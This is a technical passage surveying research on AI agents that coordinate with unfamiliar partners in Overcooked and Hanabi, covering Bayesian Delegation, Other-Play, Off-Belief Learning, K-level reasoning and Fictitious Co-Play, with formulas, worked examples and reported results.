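Here Q_Tᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ) is the value of cook i's move for finishing that cook's subtask: minus the cost of making the move and then finishing as quickly as possible. The number β expresses how efficient the agent expects cooks to be. At β = 0 it assumes that they move at random, and at very high values it assumes that they never waste a step. Wang and colleagues used 1.3. Finally, the agent updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

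P(d | moves so far) ∝ P(d) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, d).

Suppose an agent and its partner have to chop a tomato and a lettuce. The agent would need 4 timesteps for the tomato and 10 for the lettuce. The partner is in a narrow passage, with the tomato to her left and the lettuce to her right, and would need 5 timesteps for either. For brevity, this example leaves out the allocations in which they share a job. If the agent takes the tomato and the partner takes the lettuce, the prior weight is 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45. If they swap, it is 1/10 + 1/5 = 0.30. Dividing each weight by the total of 0.75 gives the first allocation a prior probability of 60% and the second 40%.

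Now the partner steps left. If she is after the tomato, stepping left leads to a total cost of 5, standing still to 6 and stepping right to 7. With β = 1.3, the formula gives these moves probabilities of 74.3%, 20.2% and 5.5%. If she is after the lettuce, the figures for left and right swap. The agent's own first move fits both allocations equally well, so it doesn't affect the result.

| Allocation | Prior | Chance that the partner steps left | Prior × chance | Updated probability |
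|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tomato, partner lettuce | 60% | 5.5% | 0.033 | 10% |
| Agent lettuce, partner tomato | 40% | 74.3% | 0.297 | 90% |

After its partner takes a single step, the agent leaves the tomato to her and goes for the lettuce. If she had stood still, the probabilities would have stayed at 60% and 40%, because standing still is equally wasteful for both jobs.

To choose its move, the agent assumes that the most probable allocation is the true one. If the partner has a different subtask, the agent predicts the partner's path and plans its own around it. If they share a subtask, the agent plans for both cooks as though one controller were moving them, then carries out its own half. This lets cooks discover how to pass things over a counter without a programmed rule. When the list of available subtasks changes, such as when someone finishes chopping, the agent calculates a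 new prior and starts again.

### Results with artificial partners and human observers

Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler agents. Uniform Priors starts by treating all allocations as equally likely. Fixed Beliefs uses the same prior as Bayesian Delegation but never updates it. Divide and Conquer rules out shared subtasks, and Greedy does whichever job it can finish fastest, ignoring its partner. The table gives the average number of timesteps over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, so lower is better.

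| Agent | Two copies | Three copies | Paired with the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With two copies, most of the benefit seems to come from the prior, since Fixed Beliefs does almost as well without learning anything from its partner's moves. Updating matters more with three cooks. It also matters when a counter divides the kitchen, so that neither cook can do every step, and the salad can be assembled in several orders. The cooks then have to settle on the same order, and agents that don't update can get stuck, with one holding a plate, the other holding lettuce, and neither putting theirs down.

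The results with unfamiliar partners are less impressive than the paper's abstract suggests. Bayesian Delegation beat Uniform Priors by about half a timestep, which is less than the standard error of either average. It did help weak partners. A Greedy agent needed 58.9 timesteps when paired with Bayesian Delegation and 71.1 when paired with another Greedy agent.

Forty-five people watched six short scenes of two artificial cooks and rated how likely each cook was to be doing each job. Bayesian Delegation's probabilities matched their ratings better than the four alternatives' did. This is some evidence that the method interprets movements as people do, although Wang and colleagues had chosen the value of β to fit data from this same experiment. No person played with any of these agents, so we don't know from this experiment whether people would enjoy cooking with Bayesian Delegation or score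 well with it.

### The cost of waiting and of guessing wrong

An agent could avoid wrong guesses by waiting until its partner's intention is obvious, but the team would then make fewer soups. The self-play average of 259 points in Cramped Room is about 13 soups, or one every 31 timesteps in a game of the usual 400. Each 31 timesteps of lost production therefore means about 20 fewer points. Hesitating with the third onion in hand delays the whole soup, though a pause while the only pot is busy may lose nothing.

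Acting early is also risky, especially with people. Carroll and colleagues found that their joint planner scored far worse with an imitation of a human player than with itself. They attribute much of the drop to the planner planning for a partner who moves with perfect efficiency, when real people are much slower. A planner that times its moves for an onion arriving in four timesteps may bring a dish to the pot far too soon and then stand in the way.

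People also take steps that are unrelated to their goal. In the chopping example, one step to the left changed the agent's plan, which is a good response if the partner wants the tomato and a bad one if she was only making room. With β = 0.3, the same step would have raised the probability that she wanted the tomato only from 40% to 55%. A low β keeps the agent from overreacting to stray steps, but the agent then needs to see more steps before it can confidently infer what its partner wants.

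Even a correct inference is useless if it arrives too late. Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021), in *Resonating Minds*, ran the original Bayesian Delegation program and found that each agent took about 28 seconds to choose a move. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) describes a real-time version of Overcooked in which a timestep lasts a quarter of a second. At that speed, the agent would make three or four moves in a 400-timestep game. (Slow responses are also a problem for language models.) Pöppel and colleagues could speed the program up by letting it plan less, but its success rate fell:

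| Agent | Seconds per timestep, both agents together | Recipes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation, full planning | 55.87 | 92% |
| Bayesian Delegation, reduced planning | 1.29 | 86% |
| Bayesian Delegation, minimal planning | 0.27 | 53% |
| Pöppel and colleagues' agent, best settings | 0.02 | 89% |

Their own agent avoids long searches. It infers what its partner intends and lets that influence its own intentions to a degree the researchers set in advance. It was fast but inefficient, averaging 61 timesteps compared with 37 for full Bayesian Delegation. The 89% also somewhat overstates performance, because the researchers tried all the settings and chose the best for each kitchen and recipe.

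Agents can also correctly identify what their partner is doing and still fail to act on it. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied agents that use a language model to choose a subtask and then carry it out over many timesteps. In an open kitchen, an existing agent called ProAgent identified its partner's current subtask correctly 78% of the time. But in 41% of those correct cases, it chose or continued a subtask that no longer suited what the partner was doing.

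Goel and colleagues' agent identified subtasks about equally well (79%), but it made this mistake only 20% of the time. It drops its current job when the partner's moves become very unlikely under an estimate that had been stable and confident, so it doesn't react to every odd step. All the partners were artificial. With one group, the agent changed plans about twice per game and earned 1,533 points, while a version that replanned every ten timesteps did so 43 times and earned 1,490. With another group, the version that replanned more often earned more, 515 points against 337. The clearest benefit is therefore that the agent needs less planning.

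### How much coordination the layouts require

In every standard layout except Forced Coordination, a capable player can make soup while the partner does nothing, so a good score may come from one player's speed. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that this is why a training method that barely enforces coordination did relatively well in these layouts.

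*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured teamwork separately from output by counting useful handovers, in which one player's action made the other's possible and the object ended up in a delivered soup. In games between people and four kinds of trained agent, the number of handovers correlated strongly with the score in Forced Coordination (0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19).

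The high correlation in Forced Coordination is not very informative, because the floor plan nearly guarantees it. Every soup takes four handovers, since three onions and a dish must cross the counter. The best human-AI teams there delivered five or six soups, for 100 or 120 points, and made 20 to 25 handovers.

The result for Counter Circuit is more useful, although a low count doesn't prove that the players ignored each other. Two cooks can also coordinate by making separate soups and keeping out of each other's way, which the measure doesn't count. Biswas and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from a scripted partner that only put onions on the middle counter for the agent to use. One agent, HSP, scored 120 points with a copy of itself but zero with this partner, so the first score didn't show whether it could use the layout's main cooperative strategy. But the failure may not have been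 specifically social. Gessler and colleagues noticed that trained agents can stop making progress when a person leaves plates on several counters, even though the agents could still do every step needed for another soup.

Forced Coordination requires two cooks, but they may not need to understand each other's intentions. Pöppel and colleagues were surprised that their agents could complete orders there without considering what their partner intended. An agent with nothing else useful to do put something on the counter, and the other agent used it. When both agents knew the orders, considering the partner's intentions did not significantly improve performance in any of the soup kitchens. When only one agent knew the orders, it helped considerably in most kitchens, because the other agent could follow its partner's lead.

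## Why self-play agents fail with strangers, and how to train without arbitrary conventions

The Overcooked agents that kept colliding with people in Coordination Ring had learned the game by playing with copies of themselves. Self-play works extremely well in competitive games such as Go, where it produces programs that beat people they have never played before, but it works badly when the stranger is a teammate, because a mismatch between the two players' plans can lower the score they share.

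### Opponents and partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Bard and colleagues point out that the equilibria of such a game are interchangeable, meaning that each player can follow a different equilibrium without changing the result. To prove this, let u(p, q) be what the first player wins when she follows policy p and her opponent follows q, and suppose that (p, q) and (p′, q′) are both equilibria. Policy q keeps her winnings as low as possible against p, so u(p, q) ≤ u(p, q′). Policy p′ wins as much as possible against q′, so u(p, q′) ≤ u(p′, q′). The same two steps starting from the other pair give u(p′, q′) ≤ u(p′, q) ≤ u(p, q), so all four values are equal.

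So a program that has found one equilibrium can play it regardless of which one its opponent prepared, and the opponent's mistakes can't hurt it.

When players share a score, strategies from different equilibria can fail when paired. Suppose two teammates each choose left or right and get a point if they match. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right, but if one player has prepared for left and the other for right, they get nothing. Some equilibria are also bad for everyone. In Hanabi, every player could give meaningless hints and ignore the hints they receive. Nobody could improve the score by changing alone, because there is no point in giving useful hints to a player who ignores them.

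The other player's mistakes also have opposite effects in competition and cooperation, as in the two small games that Carroll and colleagues use. The program plans for an opponent's most damaging reply, so a mistake can only raise its score. But a partner's mistake can only lower the score, because the program plans for the most helpful reply.

Mixed teams of people and AI have done well at the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suggest this may be because the AI players were individually skilled, rather than because they coordinated well with people.

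In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used the same self-play techniques to build agents for Hanabi and for Stratego, a competitive board game with hidden pieces. The Stratego agent played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew four and lost one, even though he could study its habits between games and it could not adapt to his. The Hanabi agent set a new record, but it was playing with copies of itself, so the record doesn't show how well it would play with a person.

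### Near-perfect scores with copies

Self-play scores in two-player Hanabi had been close to the maximum for years. In the comparison by Bard and colleagues, the best learned agent, the Bayesian Action Decoder, averaged 23.92 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 58.6% of games. Its successor, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), averaged 24.08, according to *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023).

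The next improvement came from search during the game. A method called SPARTA starts from a finished policy, the blueprint, and adds what *Learned Belief Search* (2021) describes as a Monte Carlo search. On its turn, the program randomly samples hands it might be holding, plays out the game after each possible action with the blueprint making the later moves, and picks the action with the best average result. SPARTA averaged 24.61 points. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), SPARTA raised a blueprint's share of perfect games from 63% to 75%, and a newer search method averaged 24.62 points.

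Sokota and colleagues then broke the two-player record with about a hundredth of the computing power used by the previous record-holder. With more players, WTFWThat, a hand-written program that relies on a code, had already come even closer to the maximum score. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists averages of 24.96 with four players and 24.94 with five for WTFWThat with SPARTA's search added.

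All these programs depend on their partners choosing moves in a known way. SPARTA, for instance, estimates its own hand on the assumption that its partner has been following the blueprint. If the partner has not, the estimate can be badly wrong.

### Separately trained agents on one team

Bard and colleagues tested what happens when that knowledge is missing. They built a pool from ten of the best independently trained agents from one learning method, ACHA, and the best agent from another, Rainbow. Every agent played 1,000 two-player games with a copy of itself and 1,000 with each of the others. They all averaged about 20 points or more with their copies, but their scores fell sharply with the other agents, and some scored almost nothing with any partner but their own copy. The same happened in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

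The official scoring rule makes these numbers look worse, since a team that misplays three cards gets zero. But the agents did use different codes. One gave colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card could probably be discarded, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play. Carroll and colleagues describe other agents that learned to treat "red" or "yellow" as meaning the newest card was playable. Any of these codes works if both players use it, and chance during training determines which one a pair learns.

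Rainbow agents from different training runs learned nearly the same strategy, mostly using rank hints to signal that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this is because Rainbow remembers only the last action, which leaves it few strategies to choose from. The Rainbow agent still did badly with ACHA agents.

Hand-written programs can be just as fragile. SmartBot, a rule-based program, crashed when paired with ACHA because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules assumed nobody would make. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the teams still scored zero.

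### Other-Play

Other-Play changes what agents practise for. Instead of playing with an exact copy, each agent plays with a copy that may have made its arbitrary choices differently. Hu and colleagues define an arbitrary choice using symmetries. A symmetry φ is a way of relabelling the states, actions and observations of a game that leaves its rules unchanged:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

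and likewise for the rewards and for what each player sees. If Φ is the set of all symmetries, self-play looks for the policies that maximize J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play looks for those that maximize

E_φ∼Φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

the average score when a randomly chosen symmetry has relabelled the partner's policy.

In the lever game, where nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9, the symmetries are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. Suppose an agent always pulls the third lever. Its relabelled partner pulls each of the nine equally often, so they match in one game out of nine and average about 0.11 points. The tenth lever has a different value, so no symmetry moves it, and two agents that choose it always match and score 0.9. Other-Play therefore picks the tenth lever.

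Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other designer can't get a higher expected score by using a different method. They assume that the game's description has no labels the designers could use to agree on a choice.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the game has 120 symmetries, one for each way of rearranging them. At the start of each training game, the program gives each agent its own random recolouring. If one agent says "blue" to mean "play your first card", its partner may see a hint about yellow in one game and about red in the next. The partner can't learn a special meaning for blue, so the code doesn't improve their score and the agents stop using it. Ranks are not interchangeable, because cards must be played in order from 1 to 5, so agents can still give different ranks different meanings.

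### Results with programs and people

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD. They also tested an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or neither. Each row below gives the average for 12 agents with different network designs and random seeds.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
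| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely change, so they don't reflect the large differences in cross-play. The prediction task, which does not involve symmetries, improved cross-play more on its own than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on solid information about their cards. Network design also mattered. With Other-Play alone, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, and scores fell as the networks became more complex.

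The researchers then recruited 20 people from a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told anything about either. Half of them played with the Other-Play agent first. Both agents played the same shuffles, so neither had luckier cards, but they played each shuffle with different people.

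People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On matched shuffles, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 cases, tied in two and did worse in three, which would be unlikely if the agents were equally good (p = 0.004). These averages include points scored before a team lost its last life, although the official rules would score those games as zero. Teams lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

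The test involved only 20 people and one agent of each kind, so it shows that this Other-Play agent was the better partner but not how much better the method is in general. It also shows that cross-play between random seeds can reveal little about how well an agent will play with people, since the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their seeds, yet failed with most people. In a later experiment, people preferred a rule-based agent to an Other-Play agent that scored about as well, which suggests they want more from a partner than a good score.

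### Conventions that Other-Play leaves in place

Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on telling symmetrical things apart, such as the colours in Hanabi. The worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Recolouring the cards doesn't disrupt this convention, because it treats all colours alike, but a stranger still couldn't guess it.

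A larger example is the choice between hinting by colour and hinting by rank. Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently learn to point out playable cards by rank. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues paired Other-Play agents with two test partners. Rank Bot was another Other-Play agent. Color Bot had received extra reward for colour hints early in training, so it learned to signal playable cards by colour. The Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with Rank Bot and 4.05 with Color Bot.

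*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a still simpler failure. Two players each pull one of two identical levers, see each other's choice, and pull again, scoring a point for each match. If they matched in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Swapping the names of the levers doesn't turn a player who repeats into one who switches, so Other-Play allows both habits. If an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, they will always miss the second point after scoring the first.

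Adding a third lever solves the problem. After a match, both players repeat their choice, because if they switched they would have no way to agree on which of the other two levers to pull. After a mismatch, both pull the lever that neither chose before. They have a one-in-three chance of matching in the first round and always match in the second, so they average 4/3 points in total.

Other-Play also needs someone to list the game's symmetries. This is easy in Hanabi, but finding them automatically in a large game can take an impractical amount of computation.

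### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning gets rid of arbitrary codes in a different way, by controlling what an agent is allowed to infer from past actions. In ordinary self-play, what a hint means depends on the policy that gave it, and which hints are worth giving depends on what the partner will take them to mean. Many combinations of giving and reading hints support each other, so training can settle on any of them. Hu and colleagues break the circle by using one policy to interpret the past and another to plan the future:

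1. Choose a fixed policy π₀ that all the designers know. It usually picks legal moves at random.
2. At each turn, estimate the hidden cards as if π₀ had made every move so far.
3. For each possible action, estimate the final score if everyone follows π₁, the policy being learned, from then on.
4. Shift π₁ towards the actions with the highest estimates, and repeat until it stops changing.

Written as a formula, the value of action a after history h is

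Q(a | h) = E[ R(s, a) + V(next situation) ].

The average is over the hidden states s that are likely if π₀ played up to this point, and V is the expected score if π₁ plays from the next situation onwards. The policy then turns these values into probabilities:

π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(a | h)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b | h)/T),

where T is a positive number called the temperature. When it is small, the agent nearly always picks the action with the highest value.

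Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ and T lead to only one possible π₁. On the last turn, there is no future to consider and π₀ fixes the estimate of the hidden cards, so every action has a definite value and the formula gives definite probabilities. This settles the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start of the game. Two designers who independently use the same π₀ and T will therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from errors in training.

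If π₀ is random, players can infer almost nothing from past actions about why a player chose them. A hint of "red" tells the holder that the card is red and that her other cards are not. The resulting policy is called grounded because it relies only on information the rules guarantee. It still gives useful hints because its training assumes that its partner will act sensibly on facts.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. If she doesn't end the game, Bob can guess the animal or decline to guess. He gains 10 points for a right guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gets 0.5 for declining.

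Pairs trained in self-play use the light as a code and score 10. But some pairs use "on" to mean dog and others use it to mean cat, so partners who trained separately score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise, averaging near zero. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. Guessing would then score 0 on average, so he declines to guess and gets 0.5. Alice can foresee this, so she expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 5 from removing the barrier (10 for a correct guess, minus 5 for the removal). She removes the barrier, and every pair scores 5, whether or not they trained together.

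Hanabi has too many possible histories to list, so the method uses two neural networks. One learns from games played by π₀ to predict a player's hand from what that player has seen. The other learns π₁. At each turn of a training game, the program samples an imaginary hand from the first network, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply as if that hand were real, and trains π₁ on the result. The game then continues with the real cards. Giving ordinary self-play agents the grounded estimates as extra input wouldn't work, because they could still ignore the estimates and invent codes.

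### Adding conventions one level at a time

A grounded policy wastes information, because real partners don't give hints at random. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the grounded policy as level 1 and repeat the procedure. To train level 2, they use level 1 as the new π₀, so the agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 player had made them. Level 3 uses level 2 in the same way, and so on.

The opening hint "red" shows what this adds. Taken literally, it leaves a 30% chance that the card is a 1 and therefore playable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a level-1 partner would name the colour 60% of the time if the card were a 1 and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, a level-2 player puts the chance at

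0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%.

The hint now suggests that the card is playable, because even a player with no conventions has reason to name useful cards.

The table gives the two-player scores that Hu and colleagues report for each level. The last three columns come from Fukushima and colleagues, who ran 1,000 self-play games at each level and compared how often plays failed with the failure rate expected from literal information alone. Level 5 is a released model that is not in the original paper.

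| Level | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | Predicted failure | Observed failure | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
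| 5 | – | – | – | – | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 points with practically no conventions. More than 60% of the cards it plays are fully identified by colour and rank. Another 28% are identified only by rank, and those the researchers inspected were safe to play whatever their colour. Higher levels play cards that look riskier, but their plays fail less often because they infer more from their partner's hints.

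Cross-play scores rise along with self-play scores. At level 4, separately trained agents scored only about a third of a point less together than copies of the same agent did, while Other-Play agents with the same network design fell from 24.14 in self-play to 21.77 in cross-play. The cross-play gap between the two methods was larger with three players, where level 4 averaged 23.02 and Other-Play 17.36.

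Agents that coordinate well with others of the same level don't necessarily coordinate well with everyone. From level 2 to level 4, scores with Color Bot rose by three points while scores with Rank Bot fell by one and a half, so the later levels seem to have picked up habits that suit one partner better than the other. Players at different levels can also misunderstand each other. When Fukushima and colleagues put level 1 in the first seat with a level-5 partner, its plays of unhinted cards failed 19.5 percentage points more often than expected from the literal information. A likely reason is that a level-5 player usually points out playable cards, so the lack of a hint suggests that a card isn't playable, but level 1 doesn't take this into account.

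The guarantee of a single answer also weakens in practice. In the toy game, higher levels trained separately began to diverge, because the agents learn little about very rare situations and each level amplifies the errors of the one below.

### Simultaneous moves

Off-Belief Learning also depends on players taking turns. If two players choose left or right at the same moment and the game then ends, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play and can settle on either side. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting the simultaneous choice into two turns and hiding the first player's move from the second. The second player then assumes that π₀ made the first move. This gives a single answer, though the answer may depend on who goes first.

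A single answer can still be a poor one. In the ten-lever game, the second player assumes the first pulled one of the ten levers at random. Each 1-point lever is then worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the odd lever 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so with a low temperature she picks one of the nine 1-point levers at random. The first player can foresee this and does the same. They average about 0.11 points, compared with 0.9 for Other-Play. Muglich and colleagues report a similar failure in their three-lever game, where agents trained this way choose at random.

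This matters for Overcooked, where both cooks act at every timestep. The method also needs a simulator that can continue the game from an invented situation, which is available for a card game but not for many real tasks. The policy it produces is fixed, whereas Hu and colleagues point out that people often adapt to each other and develop new conventions during a game.

### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural economics, also builds agents in levels. Level 0 plays at random, and each higher level is the best response to the one below it. Unlike in Off-Belief Learning, a level-1 agent here expects its partner's future moves to be random, so it has no reason to give hints. In the pet game, it ends the game for 1 point because a random Bob can't be relied on to use anything he learns.

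Hu and colleagues had tried this approach in Hanabi in their work on Other-Play, and separately trained agents cooperated badly. They concluded that this was to be expected because the approach can't solve the lever game. The best response to a partner who pulls levers at random is any of the nine 1-point levers, and an agent has no basis for choosing among them.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results by training all the levels at the same time. The usual procedure is to train one level for 24 hours, freeze it, and start on the next. They trained five levels together for 24 hours in total, with each level regularly downloading the latest version of the level below. In a further version, SyKLRBR, they also trained one more agent as a best response to all the levels together, with the most weight on the top two, and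 used that agent as the final player.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | – | 4.05 | a list of symmetries |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | a simulator that can start from invented hands |
| K-level, sequential | 16.97 | 17.17 | 12.36 | 14.80 | none |
| K-level, synchronous | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.90 | 17.21 | none |
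| SyKLRBR | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 | none |

Sequential training fails because the agent at each level learns the quirks of one frozen partner. A level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with its training partner and in about 20% with the others. In over 90% of those losses, the agent predicted that the fatal play would earn points and rated the safe alternatives as harmful, which suggests it had never learned to judge those situations.

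With synchronous training, the same comparison gives 23.47 and 23.16. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the partner changing during training. All the levels begin by playing almost at random and become more predictable as they learn, so an agent training with them encounters a wider range of situations. The agent also can't infer much from any particular hint, because the hint's meaning keeps shifting, so it relies more on literal information. To check this, the researchers trained networks to predict hidden cards from a level-1 partner's actions. The predictions were less accurate when the actions came from many stages of the partner's training than when they came only from its final version.

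So synchronous training has a similar effect to Off-Belief Learning, although it isn't designed to control what agents infer. Unlike Off-Belief Learning, it doesn't guarantee that separate runs will agree. SyKLRBR scores slightly lower than Off-Belief Learning in cross-play, but about the same with Rank Bot and Color Bot. Every method in the table averages less than 17 points with a bot trained to imitate people.

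### Learning which choices are arbitrary

Muglich and colleagues try to remove Other-Play's need for a list of symmetries. They also broaden what counts as a symmetry. An expected-return symmetry is any transformation that turns every policy with the best possible self-play score into another policy with that score, even if it changes the rules of the game.

In one example, two players can both choose action 0, which earns a point immediately, or both choose action 1, which earns a point one step later. Swapping the two actions changes when the reward arrives, so ordinary Other-Play doesn't count the swap as a symmetry. But both plans earn the same total, and a stranger can't tell which one a partner has settled on. The swap is therefore an expected-return symmetry, as are all ordinary symmetries.

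The set of relabellings can be too small or too large. The method is the same as self-play if there are none, but if every possible relabelling of policies is included, the agent would train mostly with partners that make no sense and would learn the best response to a random player. Requiring each relabelling to preserve top scores excludes most of these partners.

The method searched for these symmetries in Hanabi separately for each agent in the population, so the agents did not share a list of relabellings. For each agent, it trained six self-play policies and froze them. It then tried 64 random swaps of two actions, and for each swap it trained a network to relabel what the frozen policies observed so that they would still score as highly as possible. It kept the 11 relabellings that worked best and used them for Other-Play.

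| Training | Self-play | Average cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

Eleven learned relabellings did far better than the 120 exact ones, which supports the view that colour codes are only a small part of the problem in Hanabi. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Ordinary Other-Play averaged 8.61 here and 22.07 in the original experiments, which used a different learning algorithm and the extra prediction task. The new method's 21.64 is lower than that earlier result and the cross-play scores of Off-Belief Learning and SyKLRBR. Its advantage is that it requires no prior information about the game's structure.

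The method doesn't depend on turns, so it can also be used in Overcooked. Muglich and colleagues tried it in one layout of OvercookedV2. The average score for agents that hadn't trained together (cross-play) rose from 6.74 to 15.8 points, but the score for training partners (self-play) fell from 162.33 to 27.81. Even the improved cross-play score was less than a tenth of what ordinary self-play agents scored with their training partners.

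## Training with many different partners and kitchens

Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning are designed to keep arbitrary conventions out of an agent's policy. Another approach, the usual one in Overcooked, is to train the agent with so many kinds of partner that a new partner's conventions are less likely to disrupt its play. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in the game, almost all of which vary the partners but not the kitchen.

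### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple version called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP):

1. Train 32 agents in self-play. They differ only in their random seeds and never play each other.
2. Keep three saved versions, or checkpoints, of each: the untrained agent, the version that scored closest to half the final score, and the finished agent.
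3. Freeze all 96 versions so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent in games with partners drawn at random from the 96.

The new agent learns a best response to the whole set P, which is the policy π that maximizes

E_ρ∼P [ J(π, ρ) ],

where ρ is one of the partners. The different seeds supply different conventions, and the early checkpoints play the part of less skilled cooks. The checkpoints cost nothing extra because training produces them anyway. Since the partners are frozen, the new agent can't teach them its own habits and has to adjust to theirs.

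Strouse and colleagues tested how much the checkpoints matter. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in 540 timesteps across the five standard layouts. The human proxy is an artificial player trained to imitate people in recorded games.

| Test partner | Trained with all checkpoints | Trained with finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
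| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The agent trained without the checkpoints did badly, even though it had 32 separately developed partners. An agent trained with 12 partners, drawn from only four self-play runs and their checkpoints, delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy. So a range of skill helped more than a large number of experts. Scores levelled off at about 32 runs, and 128 runs gave 10.8 soups.

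### The experiment with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After a tutorial, each person played 20 one-minute games, playing each layout four times with four different agents. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned 10 cents per soup, so the average bonus of $6.74 implies about 3.4 soups per game across all agents.

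FCP was compared with a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 that had learned by playing with each other, and an agent trained with an imitation of a human player. People delivered significantly more soups with FCP than with any of these (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred FCP to all three, although the evidence that they preferred it to the agent trained with the human imitation was weak (p = 0.047).

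The recordings suggest why. FCP moved in 35% of timesteps, and in every layout except Forced Coordination it moved more than the other agents, probably because it got stuck less often. In layouts with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

This result mattered because Carroll and colleagues had got their best scores with human partners by training with imitations of people, which requires recordings of human games. But Strouse and colleagues' imitation model learned from only half of 25 recorded games, so the experiment doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. The success also doesn't carry over to every game, since Dizdarević and colleagues got weak results with FCP in Hanabi.

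### Making the partners more varied

FCP leaves the variety of its partners to chance, and many of the 32 runs could produce partners with nearly the same habits. Later methods try to produce variety deliberately.

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) gives the partners a bonus for behaving differently from one another. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, write its objective as

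E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π̄(· | sₜ)) ) ],

where rₜ is the reward from the game, π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies and α sets the size of the bonus. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible actions:

H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a | s) log π̄(a | s).

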